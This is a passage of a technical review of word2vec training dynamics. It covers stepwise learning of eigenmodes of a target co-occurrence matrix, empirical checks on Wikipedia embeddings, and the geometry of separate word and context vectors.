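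Even the looser requirement can't hold across many modes in a real vocabulary. If each of 200 modes were 85% as strong as the one before, the last would be about a hundred-trillionth as strong as the first. So we should expect a few visible steps at first, then a smooth decline. Martin and colleagues find the same in the limit of very large matrices, where the separate steps merge into a continuous sweep from the largest singular values to the smallest.

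Nearly equal eigenvalues also make the order uncertain. With eigenvalues of 1.00 and 0.99 and $s_0^2 = 0.0001$, the modes arrive at times 9.21 and 9.29, but the weaker mode comes first if its starting $s^2$ is 9% larger. In 200 dimensions, the starting values vary by about 10% by chance. If only one dimension is left for such a pair, the weaker mode decays with a time constant of 200, so training may stop long before only the stronger one remains.

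The order also depends on the weights being constant, since unequal weights couple the modes. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) trains a simplified next-word model on a squared error and finds that it learns the modes in the usual order, but that with a suitable reweighting it learns them all at the same time.

### Stopping early or choosing a smaller d

After training for time T, the model has learned the modes with τ below T, or those with λ above roughly $\ln(\lambda/s_0^2)/T$. Doubling the training time about halves this threshold. Stopping early therefore limits the rank of the embedding, as Karkada and colleagues point out, whereas in ordinary linear regression it keeps all the coefficients small.

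Reducing the embedding dimension d has nearly the same effect as stopping training early. In the example, a two-dimensional model stopped at t = 7 has strengths of 4.06 and 0.01, while a fully trained one-dimensional model has a single strength of 4.06. Karkada and colleagues use this equivalence to treat models of increasing d as successive moments in the training of one large model.

Stopping training early is exactly equivalent to using a smaller d only in the limit as the initial weights approach zero. A smaller d cuts the list of modes off sharply, but stopping early leaves modes near the threshold partly learned. If the logarithm in the threshold is 10.6, as it is for the first mode of the example, modes with eigenvalues within about 23% of the threshold are between 10% and 90% of full strength. A stopped model also has dimensions that no mode has filled yet, which still contain random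 numbers from initialization.

### Large starting vectors and large steps

With $s_0^2 = 1$ in the aligned example, the first mode is halfway to its final strength by t = 0.28, while the second starts above its target of 0.66 and shrinks towards it. There is no plateau and no clear order. From a large random start, the cubic term also matters immediately, so the modes interfere with one another before they align. Training with small steps should still end at the same best fit, because the wrong selections are saddles, but stopping early no longer gives a clean low-rank model. Noise also disappears slowly, because s² falls only as $s_0^2/(1 + s_0^2 t)$ along a mode with an eigenvalue of zero, and most eigenvalues of the Wikipedia matrix lie near zero.

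Some models may not need a small initialization to learn in stages. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (2026) proves that a nonlinear two-layer network learns in stages from a standard random initialization. For word2vec, the evidence on larger initializations comes from measured training curves, which the next section covers.

Large steps cause a different problem. If each update advances time by h, an aligned column changes from s to

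$$s\Big(1 + \frac h2(\lambda - s^2)\Big)$$

When a column is close to its final length, each update multiplies the remaining error by 1 − hλ. The column approaches that length smoothly if hλ is below 1, overshoots but settles if it is between 1 and 2, and never settles if it is above 2. The strongest mode therefore limits the step size h, and the weakest mode you want to learn determines how long to train. In the example, the strongest mode limits h to 0.49, so the second mode needs at least 27 updates to get halfway.

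Karkada and colleagues found that cutting the learning rate by 90% for the last quarter of training helped a lot, particularly for the simplified model, which seemed more sensitive to large steps than word2vec. This is probably because the logistic loss has a bounded gradient with respect to an inner product, while the quadratic loss does not. They leave a theory of finite steps to future research.

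### Earlier exact solutions

The growth equation long predates its application to word vectors and comes from research on linear networks, which multiply their input by two or more weight matrices in succession. Such a network can compute only what a single matrix could, but training it is a non-convex problem. Baldi and Hornik showed in 1989 that the squared-error loss of a two-layer linear network has saddle points but no bad local minima. Their result describes the points where training can stop, but not how long it takes to reach them.

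Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, added the time course. They assumed whitened inputs and two layers that start aligned with the data and equal in strength. The product of the two layers' strengths then follows the same S-curve, and a mode's learning time is inversely proportional to its singular value, apart from a logarithmic factor. They tested the curves on 32 input patterns with 1,000 features generated from a branching tree. Networks with small random initial weights followed the predictions closely. A nonlinear network did too, although they warned that this probably depends on the task.

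In 2019, Saxe and colleagues applied these solutions to child development. The review *Neural networks* (2023) recounts that linear networks reproduce several patterns in how infants acquire concepts, including progressive differentiation, in which infants learn broad distinctions before finer ones. The solutions again required squared error, uncorrelated inputs and small initial weights.

Another line of work drops the alignment assumption and studies gradient flow as the initialisation shrinks to zero. In *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) argue that, under further technical assumptions, gradient flow then acts like a greedy algorithm that looks for the best rank-one solution and raises the rank by one each time the current rank isn't enough. They used this equivalence to construct counterexamples to an earlier conjecture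 that gradient flow finds the solution with the smallest sum of singular values. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) conjectures the same greedy search for deeper linear networks, but *InRank* (2023) notes that the 2021 paper proves only the rank-one case.

Recent proofs extend to some nonlinear networks. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) follows the whole path from saddle to saddle for networks whose units output zero for negative inputs, and shows that each saddle adds one to the rank. The proof assumes that the training examples are perpendicular to one another. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), describing the full path for deeper networks is still an open problem.

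### The same steps in image models

The closest forerunner of the word2vec result concerns images. Simon and colleagues studied Barlow Twins, a method that trains a network to give two altered copies of an image similar vectors while keeping the coordinates of those vectors uncorrelated. For a linear model, the loss is

$$\lVert W\Gamma W^\top - I\rVert_F^2$$

where Γ records how the features of the two copies vary together. Each positive eigenvalue γ of Γ again gives an S-curve, with a waiting time of $-\ln(s_0^2\gamma)/(8\gamma)$, and negative modes decay to zero.

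Unlike in word2vec, every learned mode ends with the same strength in $W\Gamma W^\top$ and lowers the loss by the same amount, so any d positive modes would bring the loss to zero. The model learns the strongest modes only because of the training dynamics from a small initialisation. Simon and colleagues extended the result from aligned to random initialisations with a derivation they describe as informal.

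They then trained ResNet-50, a deep image network, with Barlow Twins and two other methods, VICReg and SimCLR. With small starting weights, all three showed clear steps in which the vectors gained one dimension at a time. With standard settings the steps were still recognisable, though Barlow Twins and VICReg seemed to learn a few dimensions at once. A fourth method, BYOL, did not immediately show steps.

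The theory didn't cover SimCLR, and Karkada and colleagues offer an explanation based on their expansion of its loss. Write $S_{ij}$ for the inner product of two images' vectors and β for the factor by which the loss multiplies it. For large batches of images, the loss is then approximately

$$\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{copies}}[-S_{ij}] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}\big[S_{ij} + \tfrac{\beta}{2}S_{ij}^2\big]\Big)$$

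The target is then (r − 1)/β, where r is now the co-occurrence ratio for images. If all images are equally likely, the weights are equal without any adjustment, and each mode follows the S-curve.

The derivation replaces log(1 + z) with z, which drops a second-order term, the square of an image's average similarity to all the others. With equally likely images, this term affects only the mode that has the same value for every image, so the other modes keep their order. The derivation also assumes a linear network, which is a more serious restriction. Simon and colleagues found that predictions from a linear approximation of ResNet-50 at its starting weights agreed poorly with training. Even when the approximation was taken after training, the predicted vectors captured only a little over half of the space that the real ones spanned. The expansion therefore gives a plausible reason for the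 steps under SimCLR, but it doesn't yet predict what a deep network learns at each step.

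## Checking the prediction against trained word2vec

The prediction assumes tied vectors, a loss truncated at second order, equal weights on all pairs and vectors initialised near zero. Any of these assumptions could make it wrong for word2vec as people actually train it. Karkada and colleagues tested it by training word2vec and QWEM on the same text and comparing both with a direct factorisation of M*. They published the work at NeurIPS in 2025, and the code is public.

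### The Wikipedia test

Karkada and colleagues used the November 2023 copy of English Wikipedia. They dropped every article shorter than 500 words, which left 1.58 million articles and 2.00 billion words. They then kept the 10,000 most frequent words, which make up 87% of that text, and deleted the others. Every model had one vector of 200 numbers per word. Each training batch contained 50,000 true pairs and 50,000 random ones, so k was 1.

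Word2vec was trained with its usual settings: a dynamic context window, subsampling of frequent words and an adjusted negative-sampling distribution. QWEM used equal weights apart from the window factor, so the comparison tests the shortened loss and the constant-weight condition together. The experiment also included tied least-squares fits to M*, positive PMI and plain PMI.

| | Google analogies | MEN (similarity) | WordSim353 (similarity) |
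|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| QWEM | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| M*, factorised directly | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| positive PMI | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

For an analogy such as man : woman :: king : ?, the program scales all vectors to length 1, computes "woman" minus "man" plus "king", and picks the word with the highest cosine to the result, excluding the three words in the question. Scaling only the candidate answers gave almost the same scores. The vocabulary covers 53% of the word pairs in the Google set, so these percentages apply to common words and aren't comparable with scores from larger vocabularies.

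On analogies, word2vec beats positive PMI by 17.4 points, and factorising M* recovers 15.7 of them. On this test, the approximations together account for the remaining 1.7 points. QWEM scores 1.2 points below M*, although the two would produce the same vectors given exactly equal weights and enough training. The run may have stopped before the weakest modes converged, or the window factor may have shifted the solution slightly.

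The similarity tests are much less useful here. On both, positive PMI is closer to word2vec than QWEM is, so a reader with only these two columns would choose the wrong model as the better approximation. The differences are also very small. The top four models on WordSim353 are within 0.016 of one another, while a correlation of 0.69 over 353 word pairs has a standard error of about 0.03. The similarity tests can rule out plain PMI, which performs badly because of rare and missing pairs, but they can't separate the other models.

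### Comparing directions

A benchmark score reduces two million learned numbers to one, so very different embeddings can get the same score. For example, adding a third coordinate of 1 to each of the four invented words' two-dimensional vectors raises every inner product by 1. This doesn't change the ranking of word pairs, or any rank correlation with human ratings, and "ski" minus "snow" plus "beach" still equals "surf". Comparing modes would reveal the error, because the embedding now has an all-together mode of strength 4, almost as strong as winter against summer at 4.06, while M* has a negative eigenvalue for that pattern.

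Analogies are also weak evidence because a good analogy score is compatible with more than one target matrix. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier observations that analogy structure already appears in the top eigenvectors of the table of co-occurrence ratios r, gets stronger when log r replaces r, and survives when all the word pairs that belong to the relation are removed from the corpus.

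Karkada and colleagues compared the learned directions themselves. A singular value decomposition of W gives a ranked list of patterns over the vocabulary, each of length 1. For pattern $u_i$ from word2vec and pattern $v_j$ from another model, the squared overlap is

$$(u_i^\top v_j)^2$$

The overlap equals 1 when two patterns are the same apart from sign, and 0 when they are perpendicular. For two random patterns over 10,000 words, the average is 0.0001, so a high value is very unlikely to occur by chance. Over roughly the first 60 modes, the patterns from QWEM line up closely with those from word2vec, and the patterns from positive PMI line up less well, which is the opposite of what the similarity scores suggested.

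The order of the components isn't identical in word2vec and QWEM. Judging by the nearest words, component 11 of word2vec matches component 10 of QWEM, 12 matches 11, and 13 matches 12. But for component 100, the words listed for the two models have nothing in common. A plot of the first 60 modes also leaves out the other 140 that the model uses, and the analogy scores depend on those as well.

Comparing directions alone can't always show which matrix a model has fitted. In the four-word example, the PMI table and M* have exactly the same modes, so overlaps of 1 would be consistent with either. Their eigenvalues can distinguish them, because the winter-against-summer mode has an eigenvalue of 5.08 in one table and 4.06 in the other. A full check therefore compares the squared singular values of W with the eigenvalues, as well as comparing the directions.

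### Growth curves

The theory also predicts when each mode appears. In the QWEM runs, the loss fell in steps and the vectors gained a dimension at each step, as the S-curves imply. Karkada and colleagues describe the match between QWEM's singular values and word2vec's over training as good but qualitative. This is a weaker claim than the one about final directions, because two sets of rising curves can look alike even if individual modes appear at noticeably different times.

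The assumption of a small start is fairly mild. The original word2vec program draws each starting coordinate of a word vector uniformly between −1/(2d) and 1/(2d). If a tied model starts the same way, its expected squared length along each mode is 1/(12d), or about 0.0004 at d = 200. In a 10,000-word table, any eigenvalue that stands out from the noise is thousands of times larger, so the strong modes have plenty of time to align before they reach full size.

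### Changing one ingredient at a time

To find out which simplification matters, Karkada and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that adds or removes one component at a time. They used 41 million words from the Corpus of Contemporary American English and a collection of online news, with a vocabulary of 20,000, d = 150, two random pairs per true pair and a context length of 16. They tracked the singular values in four models: plain word2vec, word2vec with the shortened series, word2vec with equal weights, and QWEM, which has both changes.

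Shortening the series barely changed the curves. The gradients explain why. Apart from a constant factor, the derivative of the loss with respect to one inner product x is

$$G_{ij}\,\big(x - M^\star_{ij}\big) \quad\text{(shortened)}, \qquad G_{ij}\,\Big(2\tanh\frac{x}{2} - M^\star_{ij}\Big) \quad\text{(full)}$$

The full loss contains the same M* and differs only in the term that slows growth, which is 8% weaker at x = 1 and 24% weaker at x = 2. While the vectors are short, both losses move them in the same directions at the same speed.

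The equal weights, however, turned out to cause the clean separation of the modes. In plain SGNS, the early pull between two words depends on their excess count, $P_{ij} - kP_iP_j$, so the first patterns to grow are the eigenmodes of the table of excess counts, where common words have by far the largest entries. The final weighted fit generally has different patterns, so the vectors have to turn as they grow, which mixes the modes. With equal weights, the early and final patterns are both eigenmodes of M*, so the vectors don't have to turn.

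So the clear sequence of modes is more a property of the reweighted loss than of word2vec as most people run it. Karkada and colleagues justify the constant-weight condition by its close match with word2vec. That seems fair for the final embeddings, since the word2vec in the Wikipedia test had its own unequal weights and still learned similar directions, but it is less convincing for the order of learning. In *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction*, a change of weights removed the order altogether, which is another reason for caution.

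The third finding is that with equal weights and the full logistic loss, the modes separated cleanly, but the weights later began to diverge. The shortened loss prevented this. The full loss has no minimum for a pair that never occurs, so its gradient never reaches zero. Many pairs must never occur in this corpus. It supplies roughly a billion pairs for 400 million cells, but if the word frequencies follow Zipf's law, two words from the rarer half of the vocabulary would occur together by chance fewer than 0.1 times on average.

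However, a tied model can't diverge under this loss. The random pairs include each word paired with itself, and the loss for that pair grows at least in proportion to the squared length of the word's vector. The vectors must therefore stop growing eventually, though possibly long after a normal run would end.

In the four-word example, where every pair occurs, the overshoot is modest. With equal weights, k = 1 and d = 2, the full loss is lowest at strengths of 4.52 for winter against summer and 0.89 for places against sports. The theory predicts 4.06 and 0.66. The patterns match the prediction, but the stronger one is 11% above its predicted strength and the weaker one 36% above. Both strengths lie between the predicted values and the PMI values of 5.08 and 1.28.

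### Repeating the check

On a home computer with a consumer graphics card, Karkada and colleagues built and factorised M* for 10,000 words in about ten minutes. They give training times of 75 minutes in one place and 12 hours in another, the longer one with a much lower learning rate. Most readers with a corpus could therefore repeat the test, along these lines:

1. Count the pairs with the same window, the same distance weighting and the same treatment of deleted words that the training program uses. Count two random halves of the corpus separately, then add them. For 10,000 words, the table takes 400 megabytes at four bytes per cell.
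2. Build M* with the value of k used in training. For the cleanest test, give every pair the same total weight $G_{ij}$ and draw the random partners by plain word frequency, because word2vec's altered draw makes the target asymmetric.
3. Diagonalise M* and sort the eigenvalues with their signs. Keep the d largest positive ones and multiply each pattern by the square root of its eigenvalue. This is the predicted embedding, apart from a rotation.
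4. Train tied vectors from small random values and save W at regular intervals. Do this with the shortened loss and the full loss, and repeat at least one of them from a different random start.
5. Decompose each saved W. Compare its squared singular values with the eigenvalues, and its patterns with those of M*.

The columns of W depend on an arbitrary rotation, so comparing them directly is not meaningful. One can subtract the average word vector before the decomposition, as principal component analysis does, or leave it in. Either choice works if it is the same for both embeddings, but otherwise the patterns can differ and their numbering can shift.

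For a single figure, take the first m patterns from each side, as the columns of $U_m$ and $V_m$, and compute

$$\frac{1}{m}\,\big\lVert U_m^\top V_m \big\rVert_F^2$$

This is 1 if the two sets span the same space and about m/V if they are unrelated, which is 0.02 for 200 modes over 10,000 words. It is worth reporting for several values of m, because agreement over the first 20 modes is weak evidence of agreement over the next 180. For comparison, the same figure for two training runs with different random starts gives a realistic ceiling, and the figure for positive PMI shows how well a plausible but wrong prediction scores.

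Comparing growth rates is a stricter test than comparing the shapes of curves. For each predicted pattern $v_j$ that the model learns, the plot of $\log \lVert W^\top v_j\rVert^2$ against time should have a slope close to $\lambda_j$ before it levels off. If the time scale is uncertain, the ratios of the slopes should still match the ratios of the $\lambda_j$, because changing the learning rate changes the growth rate of every mode by the same factor.

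### Reading a mismatch

Some disagreements are harmless. If noise rotates two modes with nearly equal eigenvalues by 22.5 degrees, as in the earlier example, their squared overlaps with the predicted modes fall to 0.85 and 0.15 appears in the neighbouring cells of the plot, but the overlap for the whole set stays at 1. A narrow block of overlaps around the diagonal therefore usually indicates only that the eigenvalues are close.

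If a learned pattern is spread over many distant modes, uneven weights $G_{ij}$ may be the cause. In that case, the growth curves tend to bend or overlap, and the earliest patterns have their largest entries on very common words. Making the weights more even should restore the separation between modes. If it doesn't, a smaller learning rate and a smaller initialisation may help.

With late drift, the directions agree with the prediction, but the squared singular values of W pass the predicted eigenvalues and keep rising. Switching to the shortened loss can confirm the cause, since the values should then level off. An earlier checkpoint of W may match the prediction better than the final one, so comparing only at the end of training can understate the theory's accuracy.

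Weak modes will nearly always disagree to some extent. Computing M* from each half of the corpus and comparing the two sets of modes shows which ones are stable. If mode 150 isn't stable between the halves, a trained model has no fixed pattern to match. Weak modes also take longest to learn, so a short run may not have reached them. A mode that is stable between the halves, well separated from its neighbours and still missing from the trained vectors after a long run is a reason to doubt the theory.

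### Evidence from other groups

As of October 2026, nobody outside the original team seems to have published a rerun of the 2025 comparison. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* and the 2026 paper by Karkada and colleagues both take the result as a premise. Any success that builds on this premise supports it indirectly, but doesn't replace a new test of trained vectors. The older spectral analysis by Jaffe and colleagues compared trained and predicted vectors, and found the lowest correlation on text.

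*Squashed Shifted PMI Matrix* provides the closest independent test of the target, using a matrix that differs from M* only by a scale factor and an added constant. On text8, with a vocabulary of 71,290 words and separate word and context vectors, SGNS answered 35.9% of the Google analogies correctly, the squashed matrix 29.4%, and shifted positive PMI 24.6%. The order is the same as on Wikipedia, but the squashed matrix reached only 82% of the SGNS score, while M* reached 97% of word2vec's score in the 2025 test.

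Plain PMI scored 31.5% on text8, slightly above the squashed table, but only 8.4% on Wikipedia. The software used for the text8 comparison probably left zeros for pairs that never occur, which would remove the worst entries. An ordinary singular value decomposition can also keep negative modes. PMI's low score in the 2025 table is therefore not a general result about factorising PMI. On Microsoft's syntactic analogies, however, the squashed table scored higher than PMI, at 34.1% against 32.3%.

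Zobnin and Elistratova (2019) present a more direct challenge in *Learning Word Embeddings without Context Vectors*. They trained SGNS with 100 dimensions on 175 million words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of about 312,000. The tied version scored worse than ordinary SGNS on all eight similarity tests, averaging 0.370 compared with 0.438. Tying lowered the score from 0.731 to 0.679 on MEN and from 0.380 to 0.286 on a test of rare words.

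The missing negative modes are the likely cause. When Zobnin and Elistratova gave five of the 100 coordinates a minus sign in the inner product, the average rose to 0.435. They also found that 27 of the 200 eigenvalues with the largest absolute values in a positive PMI table were negative. That table differs from M*, but the count suggests that negative modes can matter well before a model runs out of positive ones.

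This limits how far the 2025 results extend but doesn't contradict them, because Karkada and colleagues compared tied models with each other. They didn't test untied training, which is how most people use word2vec. They list this as a limitation, along with the absence of GloVe and of training at the largest current scales. Their vocabulary of 10,000 also excludes the rare words on which Zobnin and Elistratova found that tying did the most harm. The ablation doubled the vocabulary, but it tracked growth curves rather than how well the vectors work.

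## Models with separate word and context vectors

Standard word2vec gives every word two vectors, so its scores form the table $WW'^\top$ instead of $WW^\top$. The inner product of a word vector and a context vector can be negative even when both belong to the same word, and the table can have negative eigenvalues. Two tables with d columns each can in fact produce any table of rank d or less. With equal weights and the shortened loss, training minimises

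$$\lVert WW'^\top - M^\star\rVert_F^2$$

with no restriction except rank, so the Eckart–Young theorem applies as it stands. The best fit keeps the d eigenvalues that are largest in absolute value, whatever their signs.

In the invented four-word example with k = 1 and d = 2, the untied model keeps the modes with eigenvalues 4.06 and −1.73, so its squared error is 0.54, compared with 3.08 for the tied model. Splitting each mode's strength equally between the two tables gives "snow" and "ski" the word vector (1.01, 0.66), and "beach" and "surf" the word vector (−1.01, 0.66). The context vectors are the same except that their second coordinate is −0.66.

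| Pair | M* | word vector · context vector | word vector · word vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| a word with itself | 0.667 | 0.583 | 1.446 |
| snow–ski | 0.5 | 0.583 | 1.446 |
| snow–beach | −1.2 | −1.446 | −0.583 |
| snow–surf | −1.692 | −1.446 | −0.583 |

The untied model has a lower error, but it needs a third dimension to distinguish "snow" from "ski". The tied model uses its second dimension to separate places from sports, whereas the untied model uses its second for the all-together mode.

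### How the two tables share a mode

Gradient flow decides how much of each mode goes into each table. Write E for the table of pulls, where $E_{ij}$ is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the score of the pair (i, j). The two tables then move according to

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = E\,W', \qquad \frac{dW'}{dt} = E^\top W$$

and it follows that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(W^\top W\big) = W'^\top E^\top W + W^\top E\,W' = \frac{d}{dt}\big(W'^\top W'\big)$$

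The difference $W^\top W - W'^\top W'$ therefore never changes. Each term is a d × d Gram matrix, which contains the inner products between one table's columns. This law holds for any loss that depends on the vectors only through their scores, including the full SGNS loss with any pair weights.

In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Karkada and colleagues use this law to find the untied solution. They start the context table as a randomly rotated copy of the word table, which makes the difference zero at the start and therefore throughout training. The two tables then always have the same singular values and the same right singular vectors. Once their product equals the best fit, only one solution remains, apart from a rotation that both tables share:

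$$W = \Phi\sqrt{|\Lambda|}, \qquad W' = \Phi D\sqrt{|\Lambda|}$$

The columns of Φ are the d selected modes, Λ contains their eigenvalues, and D contains the signs of those eigenvalues. A word's context vector is therefore its word vector with the sign flipped on the modes with negative eigenvalues.

The early dynamics show where the flip comes from. While both tables are small, E is proportional to M* under equal weights, and on the clock used for the tied model the sum and difference of the tables obey

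$$\frac{d(W+W')}{dt} \approx \tfrac12 M^\star(W+W'), \qquad \frac{d(W-W')}{dt} \approx -\tfrac12 M^\star(W-W')$$

Along a positive mode, the sum of the two tables grows and their difference shrinks, so the tables become equal, while along a negative mode the difference grows and the sum shrinks, so they take opposite signs. If the tables start aligned with the modes, each mode follows the same S-curve as before, with |λ| in place of λ. With a starting strength of 0.0001, the winter-against-summer mode gets halfway to its final strength at t = 2.6, the all-together mode at t = 5.7, and the places-against-sports mode at t = 13.3.

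Most people compare word vectors with each other, not with context vectors. Their inner products are

$$WW^\top = \Phi\,|\Lambda|\,\Phi^\top$$

which becomes $|M^\star| = M^+ + M^-$ when d is large enough to hold every mode. The square of |M*| equals the square of M*, whose entries are inner products between rows of M*. So the similarity of two word vectors depends on how the two words relate to the whole vocabulary, as well as on how often they meet. In the example, the entry for "snow" and "beach" is −1.2 in M* but only −0.5 in |M*|. The inconvenience is that one has to diagonalise the full table to get even a single entry of |M*|.

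### The same fit with different word vectors

For any invertible d × d matrix A, replacing W with WA and W′ with $W'(A^{-1})^\top$ leaves every score unchanged. At d = 200, A has 40,000 free entries. Unlike the rotations allowed in a tied model, A can change the lengths and inner products of the word vectors.

In the example, the cosine between the word vectors for "snow" and "beach" is −0.40. Doubling the first coordinate of every word vector and halving that of every context vector changes the cosine to −0.81. Doing the reverse instead changes it to +0.26. All three models have the same loss, so the loss does not determine whether "snow" and "beach" are similar.

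Initialisation removes most of this freedom. Suppose W′ starts at zero and the columns of W start perpendicular, each with squared length δ. By the conservation law, the word table's squared strength on a mode with eigenvalue λ must end at

$$s^2 = \frac{\delta + \sqrt{\delta^2 + 4\lambda^2}}{2}$$

For small δ, this is close to |λ|. For δ = 10, it is 11.4 and 10.3 for the example's two modes, and the cosine between "snow" and "beach" is −0.05. A large initial δ makes the modes nearly equal in strength and hides the differences between their eigenvalues.

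The original word2vec program starts close to this case, with random word vectors and zero context vectors. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the diagonal entries of its initial $W^\top W$ are about 0.02 and the rest are close to zero. These values are negligible compared with the eigenvalues of strong modes, so a long run with small steps should end nearly balanced. A penalty on the total squared length of both tables, which word2vec lacks, would also favour the balanced solution, because that solution has the smallest total among all pairs with the same product.

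Some properties don't depend on A. If "king" minus "man" plus "woman" equals "queen" exactly, it still does after the change, although the nearest neighbour of an inexact result may change. The column space of W also stays the same. With both tables, but not with W alone, one can compute the singular value decomposition of $WW'^\top$. Its left and right singular vectors are equal for a positive mode and opposite for a negative one. Multiplying the left singular vectors by the square roots of the singular values gives the balanced word vectors, whatever the initialisation.

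### Why the word vectors lie in a cone

*The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling* (2017) reports that SGNS word vectors occupy a narrow cone and that the context vectors point the opposite way. Mimno and Thompson trained 50-dimensional vectors for about 70,000 words of text8 with a window of five. They computed the inner product of the mean word vector with the vectors of 400 words, 100 from each of four frequency bands, and all were positive. Nearly all the inner products between word and context vectors were negative.

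The negative all-together mode predicts this pattern and gets stronger as k increases. In the example at k = 5, its eigenvalue is −5.60, compared with 1.89 for the winter-against-summer mode. A balanced model with d = 2 then puts "snow" at (0.69, 1.18) and "beach" at (−0.69, 1.18), with context vectors at (0.69, −1.18) and (−0.69, −1.18). The angle between the two word vectors is 60 degrees, compared with 114 at k = 1. Every word–context inner product is negative, even for "snow" and "ski". When Mimno and Thompson increased the number of negative samples from 1 to 15, with ten random starts for each value, the average inner product with the mean vector rose steadily.

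The inner product of a context vector with the mean word vector is the average score in that context word's column, so it doesn't depend on A, and its size can be roughly checked. If every pair were independent, this average would be −log 5 = −1.61 at k = 5. Mimno and Thompson plot averages roughly between −2 and −4 for windows of 5 to 20 words, depending on word frequency. Values below −1.61 make sense because most pairs from such a large vocabulary never co-occur in text8's 17 million words. The variation with frequency could come from word2vec's 3/4-power negative sampling, which makes the target depend on how common the context word is.

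Mimno and Thompson trace the cone to the start of training, when all the scores are near zero and the random pairs together push k times as hard as the true pairs pull. This drives the two sets of vectors apart. It is the same mechanism in different terms, since the early pulls $P_{ij} - kP_iP_j$ on word i add up to $(1-k)P_i$, which is negative when k is above 1. At k = 1 the sum is zero, so plain SGNS has no initial push, whereas the equal-weight theory has one from the start. The all-together mode can still appear later. In the example with plain weights at k = 1, the best fit from the same two patterns gives it a strength of −1.68.

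GloVe vectors don't show the effect. GloVe learns a separate constant for each word and each context word, and these constants can account for an overall shift that the inner products would otherwise have to fit. Mimno and Thompson describe its word and context vectors as "noisy copies of one another".

The cone has little effect on similarity tests, as expected if it comes from a mode that affects nearly all words alike. When Mimno and Thompson subtracted the mean vector, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.556 to 0.575 on MEN and fell from 0.283 to 0.271 on SimLex. In a separate test, they flipped the sign of every column with a negative mean and then set the remaining negative entries to zero, and the MEN score fell only to 0.542. An arbitrary rotation spreads the common direction over many columns, which is why the entries in most columns lean toward one sign.

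All of this supports the idea that the mode causes the cone, but it doesn't test the sign rule for the other modes. According to the balanced solution, context vectors oppose word vectors only along negative modes. Subtracting each table's mean should therefore leave a word's two vectors in agreement along the strong positive modes. In the example, the two vectors become identical.

### Are half of the coordinates flipped?

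Assylbekov and Takhanov had already proposed a rule of the same form. Since the PMI table is symmetric, the fixed rotation or reflection in their model must be approximately symmetric too, so in a suitable basis it only flips the signs of some coordinates. They concluded from a random-matrix argument that it flips about half of them.

They checked this against the PMI spectra of two Wikipedia extracts, text8 and the larger enwik9, with vocabularies of 11,815 and 29,145 words and windows of two and five. All four eigenvalue histograms were roughly symmetric around zero and slightly skewed to the right. This contradicts an earlier theory by Arora and colleagues, in which the PMI table has mostly positive eigenvalues. But the histograms were far from the semicircle that independent entries would usually produce, so the entries depend on one another, which removes the main support for the random-matrix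 argument.

The histograms cover the whole spectrum, but an embedding keeps only the strongest modes, and the signs of those modes determine how many coordinates flip. Zobnin and Elistratova counted 27 negative modes among the top 200 of a positive PMI table, which suggests that about one in seven coordinates flips, rather than half.

Assylbekov and Takhanov also trained a model with a single table of word vectors and a fixed random list of plus and minus signs. They multiplied the entries of each word's vector by these signs to get its context vector, which halved the number of parameters.

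| Corpus and model | WordSim353 | MEN | Google analogies | Microsoft analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text8, SGNS | 0.681 | 0.241 | 30.7% | 28.6% |
| text8, one table with signs | 0.637 | 0.215 | 31.4% | 31.9% |
| enwik9, SGNS | 0.671 | 0.268 | 55.8% | 41.0% |
| enwik9, one table with signs | 0.633 | 0.236 | 51.6% | 42.9% |

Assylbekov and Takhanov call the two models comparable and take this as support for their theorem. The version with signs scored lower on every similarity test, including two not shown here, but higher in three of the four analogy comparisons. The evidence for a half-and-half split is weak because they didn't compare different proportions of minus signs. Under the simplified loss, a model with p plus signs and q minus signs keeps the p largest positive modes and the q most negative ones. If 27 of the top 200 modes are negative, a half-and-half split replaces 73 of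 the positive ones with weaker negative ones. Zobnin and Elistratova used five minus signs out of 100 and nearly matched ordinary SGNS on similarity.

The two accounts of context vectors are also compatible, because a word's two vectors can point in broadly opposite directions even when only some coordinates flip, provided a strong mode is among them. In the example at k = 5, only one of the two coordinates flips, but it accounts for 75% of each vector's squared length, so the cosine between the word's two vectors is −0.50. Assylbekov and Takhanov's theory doesn't account for this because it assumes that word vectors average to zero and treats log k as a harmless constant shift. That shift strengthens the all-together mode and produces the cone.

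They also suggest that the unflipped coordinates encode meaning and the flipped ones grammar, but leave this for later work. Salle and Villavicencio's finding that negative PMI captures grammar is loosely consistent with this idea, although a negative entry in the table isn't the same as a negative mode.

### What the Wikipedia spectrum means for untied models

The spectrum of M* on Wikipedia is roughly symmetric, which matters more for untied models than for tied ones. Karkada and colleagues measured the spectrum in 2026 on a table for 25,000 words, built from 2.72 billion words of text. The spectrum has no spike at zero, so the table is far from low rank.

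An untied model splits its d dimensions between the positive and negative modes of this spectrum. If n of the d strongest modes are negative, its word vectors contain only the first d − n positive modes, and the overlap between its column space and that of a tied model is (d − n)/d. This overlap would be 0.5 if the top modes were split evenly between positive and negative, and 0.87 with Zobnin and Elistratova's count. A trained untied model should therefore differ somewhat from the tied prediction even if the theory is exactly right.

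The positive modes that remain keep their patterns and, in the balanced solution, their strengths. Results about individual positive modes therefore still hold, with different numbering, but results about lengths, cosines and nearest neighbours don't, because the negative modes add coordinates to every word vector. Karkada and colleagues met this problem in their work on months and years, where they fitted a curve to entries of M* although their word vectors depend on |M*|. They say this is why their predictions match the relative sizes of the modes but usually not the absolute scale.

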